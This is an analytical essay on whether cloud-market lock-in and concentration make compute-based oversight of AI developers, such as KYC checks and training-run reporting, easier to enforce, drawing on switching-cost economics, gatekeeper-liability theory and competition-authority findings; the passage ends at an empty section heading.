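# Does cloud lock-in make compute-based oversight of AI developers easier to enforce?

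## What compute-based oversight is, and why lock-in might help it

Compute-based oversight is the supervision of AI developers through the computing power they use. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies because data centers are so expensive to build. A government that wants to know who is training such a model can therefore place duties on the cloud company as well as the developer. A handful of companies hold most of the cloud market, and customers often find it costly to leave them. Both facts might make the rules easier to enforce, but this is uncertain because a duty on cloud companies affects only the developers who keep using them.

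Suppose a developer with a few hundred employees trains its models on one large company's cloud. A new law requires the cloud company to verify who the developer is and who owns or controls it, and to tell a government agency about any training run above a certain size. The developer is doing nothing illegal, but it doesn't want an agency to hold a dated record of its research, and it worries that the law may later require a permit for large training runs. Leaving would be difficult because the developer has two years left on its contract, its data is in the provider's storage, and its engineers have built their software around the provider's tools. It would also need to find as many chips elsewhere, either in another cloud, perhaps a smaller or foreign one, or in its own data center. If all these options cost too much, the developer stays and the agency gets its reports, but if one is affordable,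 developers that object to reporting can leave, and the agency's records will mainly cover those that object least.

### Compute, and who owns it

Compute is the usual shorthand for the computing power that goes into training and running AI models. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, typically a multiplication or an addition. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP, the number of operations in a whole training run, from FLOPS, the number that a chip or a cluster of chips can perform each second. Laws use both measures. The total for a run is roughly:

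number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34% of their peak speed. With the H100's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic, just under 10^15 operations per second, the same formula gives about 38,000 chips. Either way, the developer needs tens of thousands of chips at one site or at sites it can link together. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many.

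Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It usually begins with a long stage on a huge body of text and continues with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which shape the model for particular uses. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The compute thresholds in current laws apply only to compute used for training.

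Regulators like compute because it is easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out that large clusters are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. They add that chips and their use are easy to count, and that an authority can deny someone a physical chip in a way that it cannot deny them an algorithm. Very few companies make the chips or run the data centers. Heim et al. concede that compute becomes less useful for oversight over time, because better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for any given capability, which makes that capability easier to reach without being detected.

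A developer can rent compute or own it. The largest providers are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out AI chips along with storage, databases and many other services. Neoclouds are smaller firms whose main business is to buy AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, and rent them out. Hardware that a developer owns or controls is called an on-premise cluster, even if it is far from the developer's offices. Some companies are both developers and providers. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centers and rents capacity to others.

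### Three tools

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule applies to compute providers, the firms that make large-scale AI hardware available to developers. They must verify who a customer is, and who ultimately owns or controls it, before or while renting out chips. Banks work under similar rules. Heim and colleagues expect that providers would often keep this information and give it to the authority only in response to a warrant or some other legal power. The records help investigators connect an account with a real company after something has gone wrong, and they let providers turn away customers whom the law bars.

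Developers, cloud providers or both may have to report training runs above a compute threshold to the authority, sometimes with details of the developer's security measures and safety tests. A developer knows exactly what it is training but may have reasons not to disclose it. A provider has less to hide, but it can tell only that a customer has used many chips for a long time in a pattern that looks like training. An agency that receives both reports can compare them.

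Compute monitoring is the continuous measurement of how much compute a customer uses, and for what broad kind of work. Proposals usually assign this to data center operators. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors of the largest data centers could receive detailed but anonymized usage reports, to rule out large undeclared runs. Developers can also measure their own use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log all the compute it uses in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour), labeled by type of work, and to publish a summary. They concede that companies under pressure could game the basic version of this scheme. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, voluntarily released a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of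 AI development inside frontier labs*. When developers measure their own use, it makes no difference to the authority whether they could leave their cloud provider.

### Four jobs for compute providers

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for overseeing AI developers through cloud companies, which they give four roles. As securers, providers would protect model weights and training data from theft, extending the guards, locks and firewalls they already maintain. As record keepers, they would retain basic information about large customers and their usage. As verifiers, they would take a more active role, checking that a customer is who it claims to be and that its actual use of the chips fits what it has told the government, much as a bank may ask a client to explain an odd transfer. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off access. For example, they could refuse to release the chips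 for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the authorities.

Cloud providers are well placed to help with oversight, partly because they already meter usage for billing, know roughly what their hardware is doing, and can close an account on their own. One provider typically serves several AI firms, so an agency that supervises it can observe all of them. Almost no customer uses enough compute to come near the threshold, so the provider can leave other customers alone. Heim and colleagues compare the arrangement to duties that governments already put on airlines, telephone companies and banks, and note that far fewer firms can host frontier AI work than can open a bank account. They judge that providers today can verify identities and count compute for large jobs, but cannot confirm what data a customer trained on without looking at its code or data.

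Lock-in plays no part in this argument. The scheme needs customers to stay with providers who report on them, and the paper gives no economic reason why they would. It acknowledges that success depends on many countries adopting the scheme together, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Strong lock-in would substitute for some of that cooperation, because weaker rules elsewhere matter less if developers cannot afford to move.

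Heim and colleagues count a company that uses its own data centers as a compute provider, so that no developer can avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. This closes the legal loophole but doesn't provide independent reporting. When a company's data center division reports on the same company's AI laboratory, the agency again relies on the developer's own account, which the use of cloud companies was supposed to improve on.

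### What the law requires now

The United States came closest to this design in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with how they protected their model weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networks had to disclose the clusters' existence and location. (At 34% of its peak, a cluster of exactly that size would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 34 days.) Cloud companies had a narrower duty. They were to identify foreign customers and tell the Department of Commerce when one of them trained a model above the threshold. Domestic developers reported on themselves, and as Heim and colleagues observed, the order did not settle how anyone would verify their reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

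The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and takes on further duties for testing, security and incident reporting. These provisions have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. The Act places these duties on the "provider", which here means the company that develops the model. The cloud company that rents out the chips has no matching duty to report the run.

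California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above the threshold to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but it does not require them to announce training runs or require compute providers to report anything.

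Newer state efforts have followed the same pattern, focusing on developers and those who audit them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has since added laws on AI auditors, and in September 2026 its governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

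The 10^26 threshold may also be too high by now. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, and commented that it looked like bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest could still be above the threshold. Even so, a model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, and its release triggers no transparency report. Lower compute requirements also give developers a wider choice of suppliers. By the formula above, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs about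 11,000 H100s for 90 days, and more suppliers can provide 11,000 chips than 38,000.

For compute providers in the United States, the main new restriction comes from export law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule applies regardless of what those companies train. Microsoft wants a broader duty. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported in December that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would renew his call for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behavior. Microsoft presumably does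 not expect to lose many customers over such a duty. But the article describes the proposal as aimed at major US cloud providers, and if smaller ones were exempt, some customers would have an obvious alternative.

### Two hypotheses and three ways out

The claim that the structure of the cloud market helps enforcement may mean either of two things. The first, the concentration hypothesis, is that rules are easier to enforce when there are few firms to supervise. An agency with a small staff can get to know each provider, inspect it and punish it if it fails to report. Belfield argues along these lines that governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He compares the AI supply chain favorably with the nuclear one because the controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three.

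The lock-in hypothesis is that rules are easier to enforce because developers face such high switching costs, in money, time, engineering and unexpired contracts, that they will accept identity checks and reporting rather than move. A provider that knows this has less reason to be lenient with them. If the hypothesis is right, a new rule should cause little displacement (movement of training to suppliers or countries outside the rule), and the customers with the highest switching costs should move least.

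Market concentration and customer lock-in can exist separately. If a market had three clouds, all under the same rule, and customers could move between them overnight for free, there would be no lock-in. The rule would still hold, because every cloud a customer could move to would be subject to it. If the market instead had 200 small clouds, each with proprietary tools that made it hard to leave, customers would stay where they were, but the agency would have 200 firms to supervise. Evidence that the real market is concentrated is therefore little evidence about whether its customers are locked in, and an argument for oversight that needs only concentration should not count lock-in as support.

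Both hypotheses must account for the ways a developer can avoid a provider's reports. One way is to own an on-premise cluster, which leaves no outside provider to report on the developer, however few such providers there are. This takes a great deal of capital, but the developers who can raise it are likely to be the ones regulators most want to watch.

Another option is to rent from a smaller or a foreign provider. Neoclouds add to the number of firms that an agency must supervise and give dissatisfied customers an alternative to the hyperscalers, but they depend heavily on a single supplier, Nvidia. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to provide lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report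 is accurate, Nvidia is already collecting some of the information that a KYC rule would require, and it can do so because chip supply is concentrated, whether or not the neoclouds' customers are locked in.

The remaining way to avoid oversight is decentralized training, in which many separate sites, joined by ordinary or long-distance networks, train one model together. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs required chips in the same physical location, and Belfield acknowledged that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling. A developer that can spread a run across several providers may keep each one's share below the reporting threshold, a practice known as compute structuring. A developer can also split a run over time, with one provider hosting the first part and another the next, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers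 to record the rate at which a customer computes as well as the total. Switching costs do not prevent a developer from splitting a run, because it can keep its old provider as one site among several without breaking its contract.

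## What the economics of switching costs predicts

Economists have studied switching costs in earnest since the 1980s, mostly to learn how they affect prices. In the same decade, legal scholars began to study when a government can usefully make one private firm police another. Neither group was writing about AI, but combining their work gives a fairly definite prediction of which developers would stay with a cloud provider that reports on them and which would leave.

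### Low prices first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, say a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. The investment may be equipment, the work of setting up a relationship, or the time spent learning to use a product. Customers incur learning costs only once, so engineers who already know two clouds can move between them without retraining. Transaction costs, such as the cost of copying a large body of training data, recur with every move. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, adds "artificial" costs that sellers impose through, for example, discounts for repeat purchases. A cloud contract that commits a customer to spend a fixed sum over three years has much the same effect.

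In the basic model, two identical firms compete for one customer, who buys once in each of two periods, and neither firm can promise its second-period price in advance. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching suppliers between periods costs the customer s. In the second period, the rival cannot profitably charge less than c₂, and the customer would also have to pay s to switch, so the current supplier can charge just under c₂ + s. Both firms anticipate that whoever wins the customer will make a profit of s in the second period, so they bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s.

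Suppose that a service costs 100 to provide in each of two periods and that switching providers costs the customer 30. The customer pays 70 in the first period and 130 in the second, for a total of 200, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost. In this simplest case, lock-in changes the timing of the payments but not the total. Farrell and Klemperer therefore warn against concluding from a high later price that the market as a whole is uncompetitive.

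Buyers usually do worse in real markets. A seller may spend its expected profits on marketing instead of offering a lower first price, or it may be unable to lower that price enough. Klemperer shows that, after a period of hard competition for customers, a market with switching costs can settle at the prices a cartel would charge. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on average, although Cabral (2012) still thought it worth re-examining whether they generally make markets more or less competitive.

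Farrell and Klemperer note in passing that a seller can exploit a locked-in customer through low quality as well as high prices. They do not apply their model to regulation, but a duty to report on the customer works much like a fall in quality. Suppose a new rule obliges the current supplier to report on its customer, the rival is outside the rule, and the customer would pay 10 to avoid being reported on. The customer was already on the point of leaving at a price of 130, so the supplier must cut its price to 120 to keep it. The supplier will do so because it still makes a profit of 20. The authority gets its report, and the supplier bears the cost of the rule through the lower price. If the customer would pay 40 to avoid the report, the supplier would have to charge 90, which is below its cost of 100, so the customer leaves.

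The switching cost of 30 limits how much unwanted oversight a customer will accept before leaving, but the provider already relies on that same 30 to keep its prices high. An authority that measured only the cost of moving would therefore overestimate how much oversight the customer would accept, unless the provider is willing to give back some of its profit.

### What buyers do when they see it coming

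Farrell and Klemperer describe most of the defenses available to a customer that expects to pay more later. It can insist on a contract that fixes all future prices. It can pay the start-up cost of a second supplier to discourage the first from overcharging. It can even commit itself to ignoring switching costs in later purchases, so that the current supplier has to compete as if there were none. A seller may also license its product to a competitor so that customers trust the seller not to exploit them later.

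The survey's example closest to cloud computing is the US government's purchase of mainframe computers in the 1970s. The economist Shane Greenstein found that a federal agency was likely to buy its next system from the vendor it already had, even after accounting for other reasons the agency and vendor might suit each other. Greenstein also described how agencies in the late 1970s, knowing they were locked in, used their procurement rules to push vendors into making their machines compatible with rivals'.

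AI developers are at least as well placed to do this. A developer signing a compute contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars has presumably considered what happens when it ends. A developer that expects oversight and dislikes it has an extra reason to stay able to switch providers. It can write software that runs on several clouds, sign for shorter terms and keep a second provider. Switching costs therefore depend partly on the developer's own choices, and the developers most hostile to reporting have the strongest reason to keep them low.

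Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, adds that foresighted buyers respond less to a low opening price because they expect a firm with many customers to charge more afterwards. Buyers can foresee the effects of a reporting rule in the same way. If everyone in the numerical example knows from the start that the rule will apply in the second period, a supplier under the rule expects a later profit of only 20, so it opens at 80 and charges 120 afterwards. With the burden of 10, the customer's total is 210. Suppliers outside the rule, competing with one another, still offer 70 and then 130, for a total of 200. A new customer would pick one of them even if s were 300, because it has not yet paid anything that it would have to pay again.

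Switching costs also affect how many suppliers there are. A firm that has many captive customers and must charge everyone the same price prefers to keep that price high, which lets small entrants win new customers by charging less. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat-cat" effect. Entry is much harder for a firm that needs the incumbents' existing customers to reach a viable size. *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer 1987) shows that an incumbent's large customer base, combined with high switching costs, can keep such a firm out altogether. The likely result is a few large, old firms alongside small new ones.

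The switching costs that keep existing customers in place can also make the market less concentrated by encouraging small providers to enter, and an agency would have to supervise each of them. This effect should be weaker for the largest compute contracts because providers and developers negotiate these individually, so a hyperscaler can offer a new developer a low price without cutting prices for existing customers.

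### When one firm can police another

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave the subject its legal terms. A gatekeeper is a private party that can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding its cooperation, and gatekeeper liability is the penalty for failing to withhold it. The usual examples are lawyers and accountants, whose signatures a company needs before it can sell securities. Cloud providers fit the definition because a developer without its own hardware cannot train a large model unless a provider rents it the chips.

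Gilson's *The Devolution of the Legal Profession* (1990) sets out the conditions under which gatekeeping works. The wrongdoer must need a service that the gatekeeper is able to refuse. The gatekeeper must be able to tell fairly accurately when a client means to misuse the service, and must be willing to refuse it. Clients must be unable to punish the gatekeeper for refusing by going elsewhere.

Gilson answers the last problem with switching costs, and the article is the closest this literature comes to a direct argument for the lock-in hypothesis. Gilson argues that lawyers could once refuse to bring litigation meant only to impose costs on a client's competitor, because the client could not easily replace them. A new firm would have needed years to learn the client's business, and the client would have needed years to find out whether the new firm was any good. As the relationship with the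 existing firm lengthened, its lawyers became both harder to replace and better able to spot misuse.

Then large companies hired experienced lawyers as in-house counsel, who could work out what the company needed, choose an outside specialist for each job and judge the result. In a 1959 survey of 286 manufacturers, three quarters kept outside counsel on a continuing basis. By 1983, none of the thirteen large corporate legal departments in one study gave any one firm more than 20% of its spending on outside lawyers, although some had earlier given a single firm over 30%. Gilson argues that as outside lawyers lost their hold on clients, they also lost their power to refuse them. Gilson admits that this history is stylized and offers no reliable data that the old system ever worked well.

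The parallel with cloud computing is only partial. AI developers employ people who have run very large clusters and can compare providers as expertly as an in-house lawyer compares law firms. But Gilson's switching costs came mainly from ignorance, which expertise removes. A cloud customer also has to move data, rewrite software and pay out a contract, and expertise reduces these costs only in part. Gilson's history is better evidence that a gatekeeper's hold on its clients can weaken as they learn than that cloud providers' hold has already weakened.

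The source of the duty also differs. Gilson's lawyers refused work out of professional conscience, so a client could always look for a less scrupulous lawyer. Kraakman was mainly concerned with gatekeepers who have a legal duty. If every provider has the same legal duty and the authority can make them all comply, a customer gains nothing by looking for a lenient one.

### When a developer leaves

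A single inequality can hold most of this together. A developer leaves its supervised provider if

T × v > S + T × p + q × F

T is the number of years the developer is planning for. v is the yearly burden it would avoid by leaving: staff time spent on paperwork, the risk that its plans leak, and whatever it would pay to keep an agency from knowing about its training runs. S is the one-time switching cost. p is the yearly disadvantage of the alternative, in higher rent or poorer performance. If leaving breaks the law, q is the chance that the authority catches the developer, and F is the penalty. If the move is lawful, q × F is zero.

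The following numbers are illustrative and in millions of dollars. T is three years, and v is $6 million a year except in the last row.

| Developer's situation | Gain from leaving (T × v) | S | T × p | Cost of leaving before any penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer, costlier alternative | 18 | 30 | 30 | 60 | Stays |
| Same, but switching is free | 18 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Stays |
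| Existing customer, equally good alternative | 18 | 30 | 0 | 30 | Stays |
| New customer, equally good alternative | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves unless q × F exceeds 18 |
| Existing customer that values secrecy at $50m a year, costlier alternative | 150 | 30 | 30 | 60 | Leaves unless q × F exceeds 90 |

In the first case, the developer would pay $60 million to avoid three years of reporting that would cost it $18 million, so it stays. It would stay even with no switching cost, as the second row shows, because the alternative costs $10 million more every year. The shortage of good compute elsewhere keeps this developer in place, though an observer might well say that it is locked in. If cheap unsupervised capacity came onto the market, p would fall, and only then would the switching cost affect the developer's decision.

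In the third row, the alternative is just as good, so only the switching cost, S, keeps the existing customer from leaving. At $30 million, it is large enough. A new customer in the same market has no switching cost and leaves. For the developer in the last row, the switching cost and the scarcity together are $90 million too small to prevent a move.

The expected penalty would have to make up the difference, and for some developers it cannot. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), which makes an economic case for holding online platforms responsible for harm their users do, stresses that many wrongdoers are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay for the damage they cause. A start-up with $200 million in assets cannot lose more than that in fines. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty, q × F, is at most $20 million, far below the $90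 million needed. Prison or a ban on doing business might deter its managers further, but a bigger fine would not. This is one reason for putting duties on the provider, which usually has more to lose.

### Who stays and who goes

Rearranging the inequality shows that the developer leaves if T × (v − p) exceeds S + q × F. If the alternative costs more each year than the oversight does (p > v), the left side is negative and the developer stays regardless of S. Lock-in can therefore make a difference only to developers for whom v is greater than p.

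With no penalty, lock-in changes the decision of exactly those developers whose v lies between p and p + S/T. In the illustration, S/T is $10 million a year. When p is also $10 million, lock-in keeps developers who value escape at between $10 million and $20 million a year from leaving. When p is zero, it keeps those who value escape at up to $10 million. If most developers find reporting a modest nuisance, as seems likely, many more of them fall in the lower range. Lock-in should therefore matter most when an equally good unsupervised supplier exists, and it may have very little effect when chips are hard to find anywhere.

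The length of the plan also matters, because the developer pays S once and bears v every year. Switching costs are therefore better at delaying departures than at preventing them. In the third row, the two sides balance at five years. A developer that expected to train models for ten years would leave, because it would save $60 million at a cost of $30 million.

Existing customers should move less than new ones, and the difference should shrink when their contracts come up for renewal. If $20 million of the $30 million in the third row is money the developer has promised to spend with its provider, S drops to $10 million on the day the contract ends. The gain of $18 million then exceeds S, so leaving is worthwhile. If lock-in is what keeps developers with their providers, displacement after a new rule should arrive late and cluster around renewal dates. Developers founded after the rule should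 go straight to unsupervised suppliers if those suppliers are good enough.

Another supplier can also pay a customer's cost of moving. Farrell and Klemperer cite telephone companies that make one-time payments to customers who leave a rival, and economics departments that pay more to professors who come from elsewhere. An unsupervised provider with idle chips might offer a developer free months, help with its software, or cash toward the old contract. S in the inequality is the cost left to the developer after all such offers, so it may be much less than the total cost of moving.

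Lock-in is least effective at keeping the developers who most want to avoid oversight, because a high enough v exceeds any fixed S. If they plan ahead, these developers also have the strongest reason to keep S small. A high compliance rate could hide this effect. If 95 developers out of 100 value secrecy at $6 million a year and five value it at $50 million, then in the first situation in the table the authority receives reports from 95% of them. The other five may include the developers that led the authority to want reports in the first place. A high v doesn't necessarily imply bad intentions, since a company might have a valuable trade secret.

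Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos study an incumbent whose customers have different switching costs and find that even those who can switch easily are valuable to it. The incumbent therefore has some reason to compete for them, perhaps with better prices. A regulator that looks only at the average customer will miss the group for which competition is fiercest, and a provider can quietly attract that group by being relaxed about reporting.

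Wider legal coverage can have the same effect as lock-in, because putting the alternative provider under the same duty reduces the left side of the inequality to zero. Partial coverage also helps if the providers still outside the rule are slower, smaller or less reliable, because that raises p for the developer.

A duty placed on the developer has a similar effect. The developer still owes the report after it moves, and it risks F if it moves to avoid filing it. Gilson discusses a comparable rule for companies that shop around for a friendly accountant, which requires them to disclose that they have changed auditors and why. A rule that developers above a certain size must tell the authority when they change compute providers would raise q with little effort, and it would work best against customers that a provider had just refused.

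Finally, multi-homing lowers S. A developer that already uses two clouds has paid for most of the learning and has software that runs on both. If its remaining cost of moving is $6 million and the second cloud is unsupervised and equally good, the $18 million gain more than covers that cost. If it moves only the training run it wants to hide, it avoids most of v and pays any extra cost of the second cloud on only a fraction of its compute.

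When a customer uses several cloud providers, each one sees less of its total usage. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticizes earlier theory for assuming that a single gatekeeper monitors each transaction, or that any one of several could stop a fraud alone. In practice, a company uses lawyers, bankers and accountants together, and how well each can prevent wrongdoing can depend on the others. Tuch suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. The equivalent for compute would be to add up each customer's usage across all its providers, which would expose compute structuring, the splitting of workloads among providers to avoid oversight.

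### Which side the provider takes

A cloud provider can undermine oversight by reporting late, interpreting the threshold in a good customer's favor, or advising that customer on how to stay under it. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* gives the usual reason for relying on third parties as gatekeepers, which is that they can prevent misconduct and usually do not benefit from it. A cloud provider, however, earns money from every hour of the training run that it is supposed to report or stop.

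Spier and Van Loo argue that online platforms have a financial incentive to admit bad actors and little reason to prevent harm to people outside their own network. They think this weakens the case for exempting platforms from liability, particularly now that automated monitoring is feasible. Their argument applies fairly well to compute. If a dangerous model harms people who don't rent compute, the provider's customers have no particular reason to complain.

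Lock-in improves the provider's incentives in one respect, by reducing the risk that reporting a developer will drive it away. Suppose that a provider expects to make $120 million from a developer over three years. If it fails to report, it has a 20% chance of a $100 million fine, an expected cost of $20 million. When the developer can easily leave, and reporting carries a 50% risk of losing it, the expected cost of reporting is $60 million, so the provider has a financial reason not to report. If high switching costs reduce that risk to 5%, the expected cost falls to $6 million, and reporting becomes the less expensive choice. Gilson describes the same mechanism for lawyers.

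If the customer is ten times as large and nothing else changes, the risk of losing it is still only 5%, but $1.2 billion is at stake, so the expected loss from reporting is again $60 million. A provider that depends on one developer may therefore shield it without being threatened, even though leaving would be expensive for the developer. Such a provider is often locked in too. If it has borrowed money to build a data center for a single developer, it will struggle to find another tenant of that size quickly. The two companies' switching costs then offset each other, and which company is in the stronger position depends on the contract.

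*Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) describes a similar problem with the outside firms that companies hire to check their compliance with the law. The insiders who choose and pay these firms do not necessarily want them to interfere with profitable rule-breaking, and the firms rarely face lawsuits, even after enormous failures. A small fixed fine for a missed report would give a dependent cloud provider just as little reason to upset its customer. To deter the provider, the penalty would have to grow with the revenue it earns from the customer it failed to report.

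### Rules that cost rivals more

Providers also influence the rules, and a large one may favor strict rules for commercial reasons. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the general theory in 1983, calling it raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit by making its competitors less efficient, even if its own costs also rise. Unlike selling below cost to drive competitors out, this doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and the firm gains even if every competitor survives. Regulation is one way to do this. Roughly, the firm gains if a rule lets it raise its price by more than the rule adds to its own average cost.

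Customer screening could easily meet this condition. Suppose every provider, large or small, needs a compliance office that costs $20 million a year. A hyperscaler with a million AI chips for rent pays $20 per chip, while a neocloud with 20,000 chips pays $1,000. If the smaller firms have to pass even a tenth of their compliance cost on to customers, the market price can rise by $100 per chip, and the hyperscaler keeps $80 of that after covering its own compliance cost. Some of the smaller firms may close, which would leave the authority with fewer providers to supervise and developers with fewer alternatives, but compute would be more expensive for everyone.

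The theory predicts that large providers will welcome duties that apply to the whole industry and resist duties that apply only to them, since those would impose costs that their smaller competitors avoid. Microsoft's call for the government to make cloud companies screen AI customers fits this prediction if small providers would be covered, and is harder to explain this way if they would be exempt. We can't infer Microsoft's motives in either case, because a company that sincerely wanted screening would also want its competitors to do it.

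The incumbent's commercial interest coincides with the authority's interest on coverage, but not on the details of the requirements. An incumbent has reason to prefer requirements with a high fixed cost, whether or not they detect anything. Identity checks can also become a switching cost, since a customer that has spent weeks proving who owns it must repeat the work to move to another supervised provider, but not to move to an unsupervised one. If customers could carry a completed check from one provider to another, unsupervised providers would lose this advantage, and moving between supervised providers would become easier relative to leaving supervision.

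### What the theory cannot settle

All the predictions above depend on the relative sizes of S, p, v and q × F, which the theory does not specify. Economists have estimated switching costs in other markets, and their results vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer report estimates of 4.12% of the loan for Norwegian bank borrowers and between 0 and 11% of the average balance for Finnish bank accounts. A study of breakfast cereal put the average cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Most of these studies assume that customers ignore the future, whereas customers in the theory look ahead. None of these figures can safely be applied to AI developers.

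Low switching does not prove that customers are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer call it naive to infer from low switching that firms do not constrain one another's prices, because a supplier may be keeping its customers by matching what they could get elsewhere. If few developers switched providers after a reporting rule, they might be locked in, unable to find spare chips elsewhere, or not much bothered by the reports. Even a direct measurement can confuse switching costs with the cost of learning about alternatives. In research on television viewing that Farrell and Klemperer cite, 72% of viewers behaved as if it was costly to change the channel and 28% as if it was costly to find out what else was on.

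Policy can also change S. Farrell and Klemperer favor measures that make products more compatible. They cite the United States, where switching costs fell substantially and the largest company cut its prices after toll-free telephone numbers became portable. Competition authorities have examined cloud services with similar aims. An AI regulator that relied on switching costs could find another part of the same government trying to reduce them.

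Some patterns would still distinguish the explanations if a rule took effect while unsupervised chips were plentiful and no more expensive. If new developers chose unsupervised providers and established ones followed as their contracts ended, switching costs would be the natural explanation for the delay. If both new and established developers stayed under supervision, lock-in could not be the reason, because the new ones would not yet be tied to a provider.

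## What competition authorities have found about leaving a cloud provider

Much of the public evidence on how hard it is to leave a cloud provider comes from competition authorities. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, studied the cloud market for a year and in October 2023 referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can investigate a whole market and decide on remedies. The CMA finished its investigation in July 2025, and in December 2026 the European Commission reached similar conclusions about Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. These authorities studied whether businesses have a real choice of supplier, not what a customer would do to avoid being reported to a government.

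### Few customers leave

Ofcom's *Cloud services market study* (2023) estimated that AWS and Microsoft together had 70% to 80% of the UK market in 2022, with Google next at 5% to 10%. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) separated raw computing, storage and networking from the tools for building software on top of them. In the raw layer, which is closer to what an AI developer rents for training, AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market across the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. The tools layer was less concentrated. The CMA expected the two companies to keep their lead because new entrants must sink a lot of money into data centers and large providers have lower average costs.

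Both authorities relied heavily on customers' accounts. Slides by Ofcom (2023) on its interim findings list 64 interviews, a survey of more than 1,000 respondents, meetings with over 50 interested parties, and formal demands for information. The CMA asked large customers about the fees for moving data, and explained in *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* that it might give more weight to customers who had switched or thought about switching, because the others had less experience to draw on.

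The CMA found that less than 1% of customers change provider each year. Using several clouds at once is more common, particularly among large customers, but they generally still spend most of their money with one provider.

The CMA concluded that barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. It did not rely only on low switching, which Farrell and Klemperer warned does not prove lock-in by itself. Many customers thought that the costs of moving or adding a provider outweighed the benefits, and AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Ofcom traced AWS's high returns to at least 2014. Ofcom also found that providers compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time, offering them discounts and technical help, and that these customers then tend to give the same provider more and more of their work.

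This is roughly what economic theory predicts, except that in the simplest model the opening discounts cancel out all the later profit. Here much of that profit seems to have remained, perhaps because so few firms can enter the market. The remaining profit also suggests that AWS and Microsoft could afford to charge some developers who dislike reporting less in order to keep them.

AWS and Microsoft dispute the CMA's assessment. An AWS spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *'Misses the mark'* accused the CMA of ignoring clear evidence of strong competition. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the market intensely competitive, citing investment by neoclouds and Google's faster growth in late 2025. If Microsoft is right about the neoclouds, both the concentration hypothesis and the lock-in hypothesis are weaker than the British market shares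 suggest.

### The price of moving a training dataset

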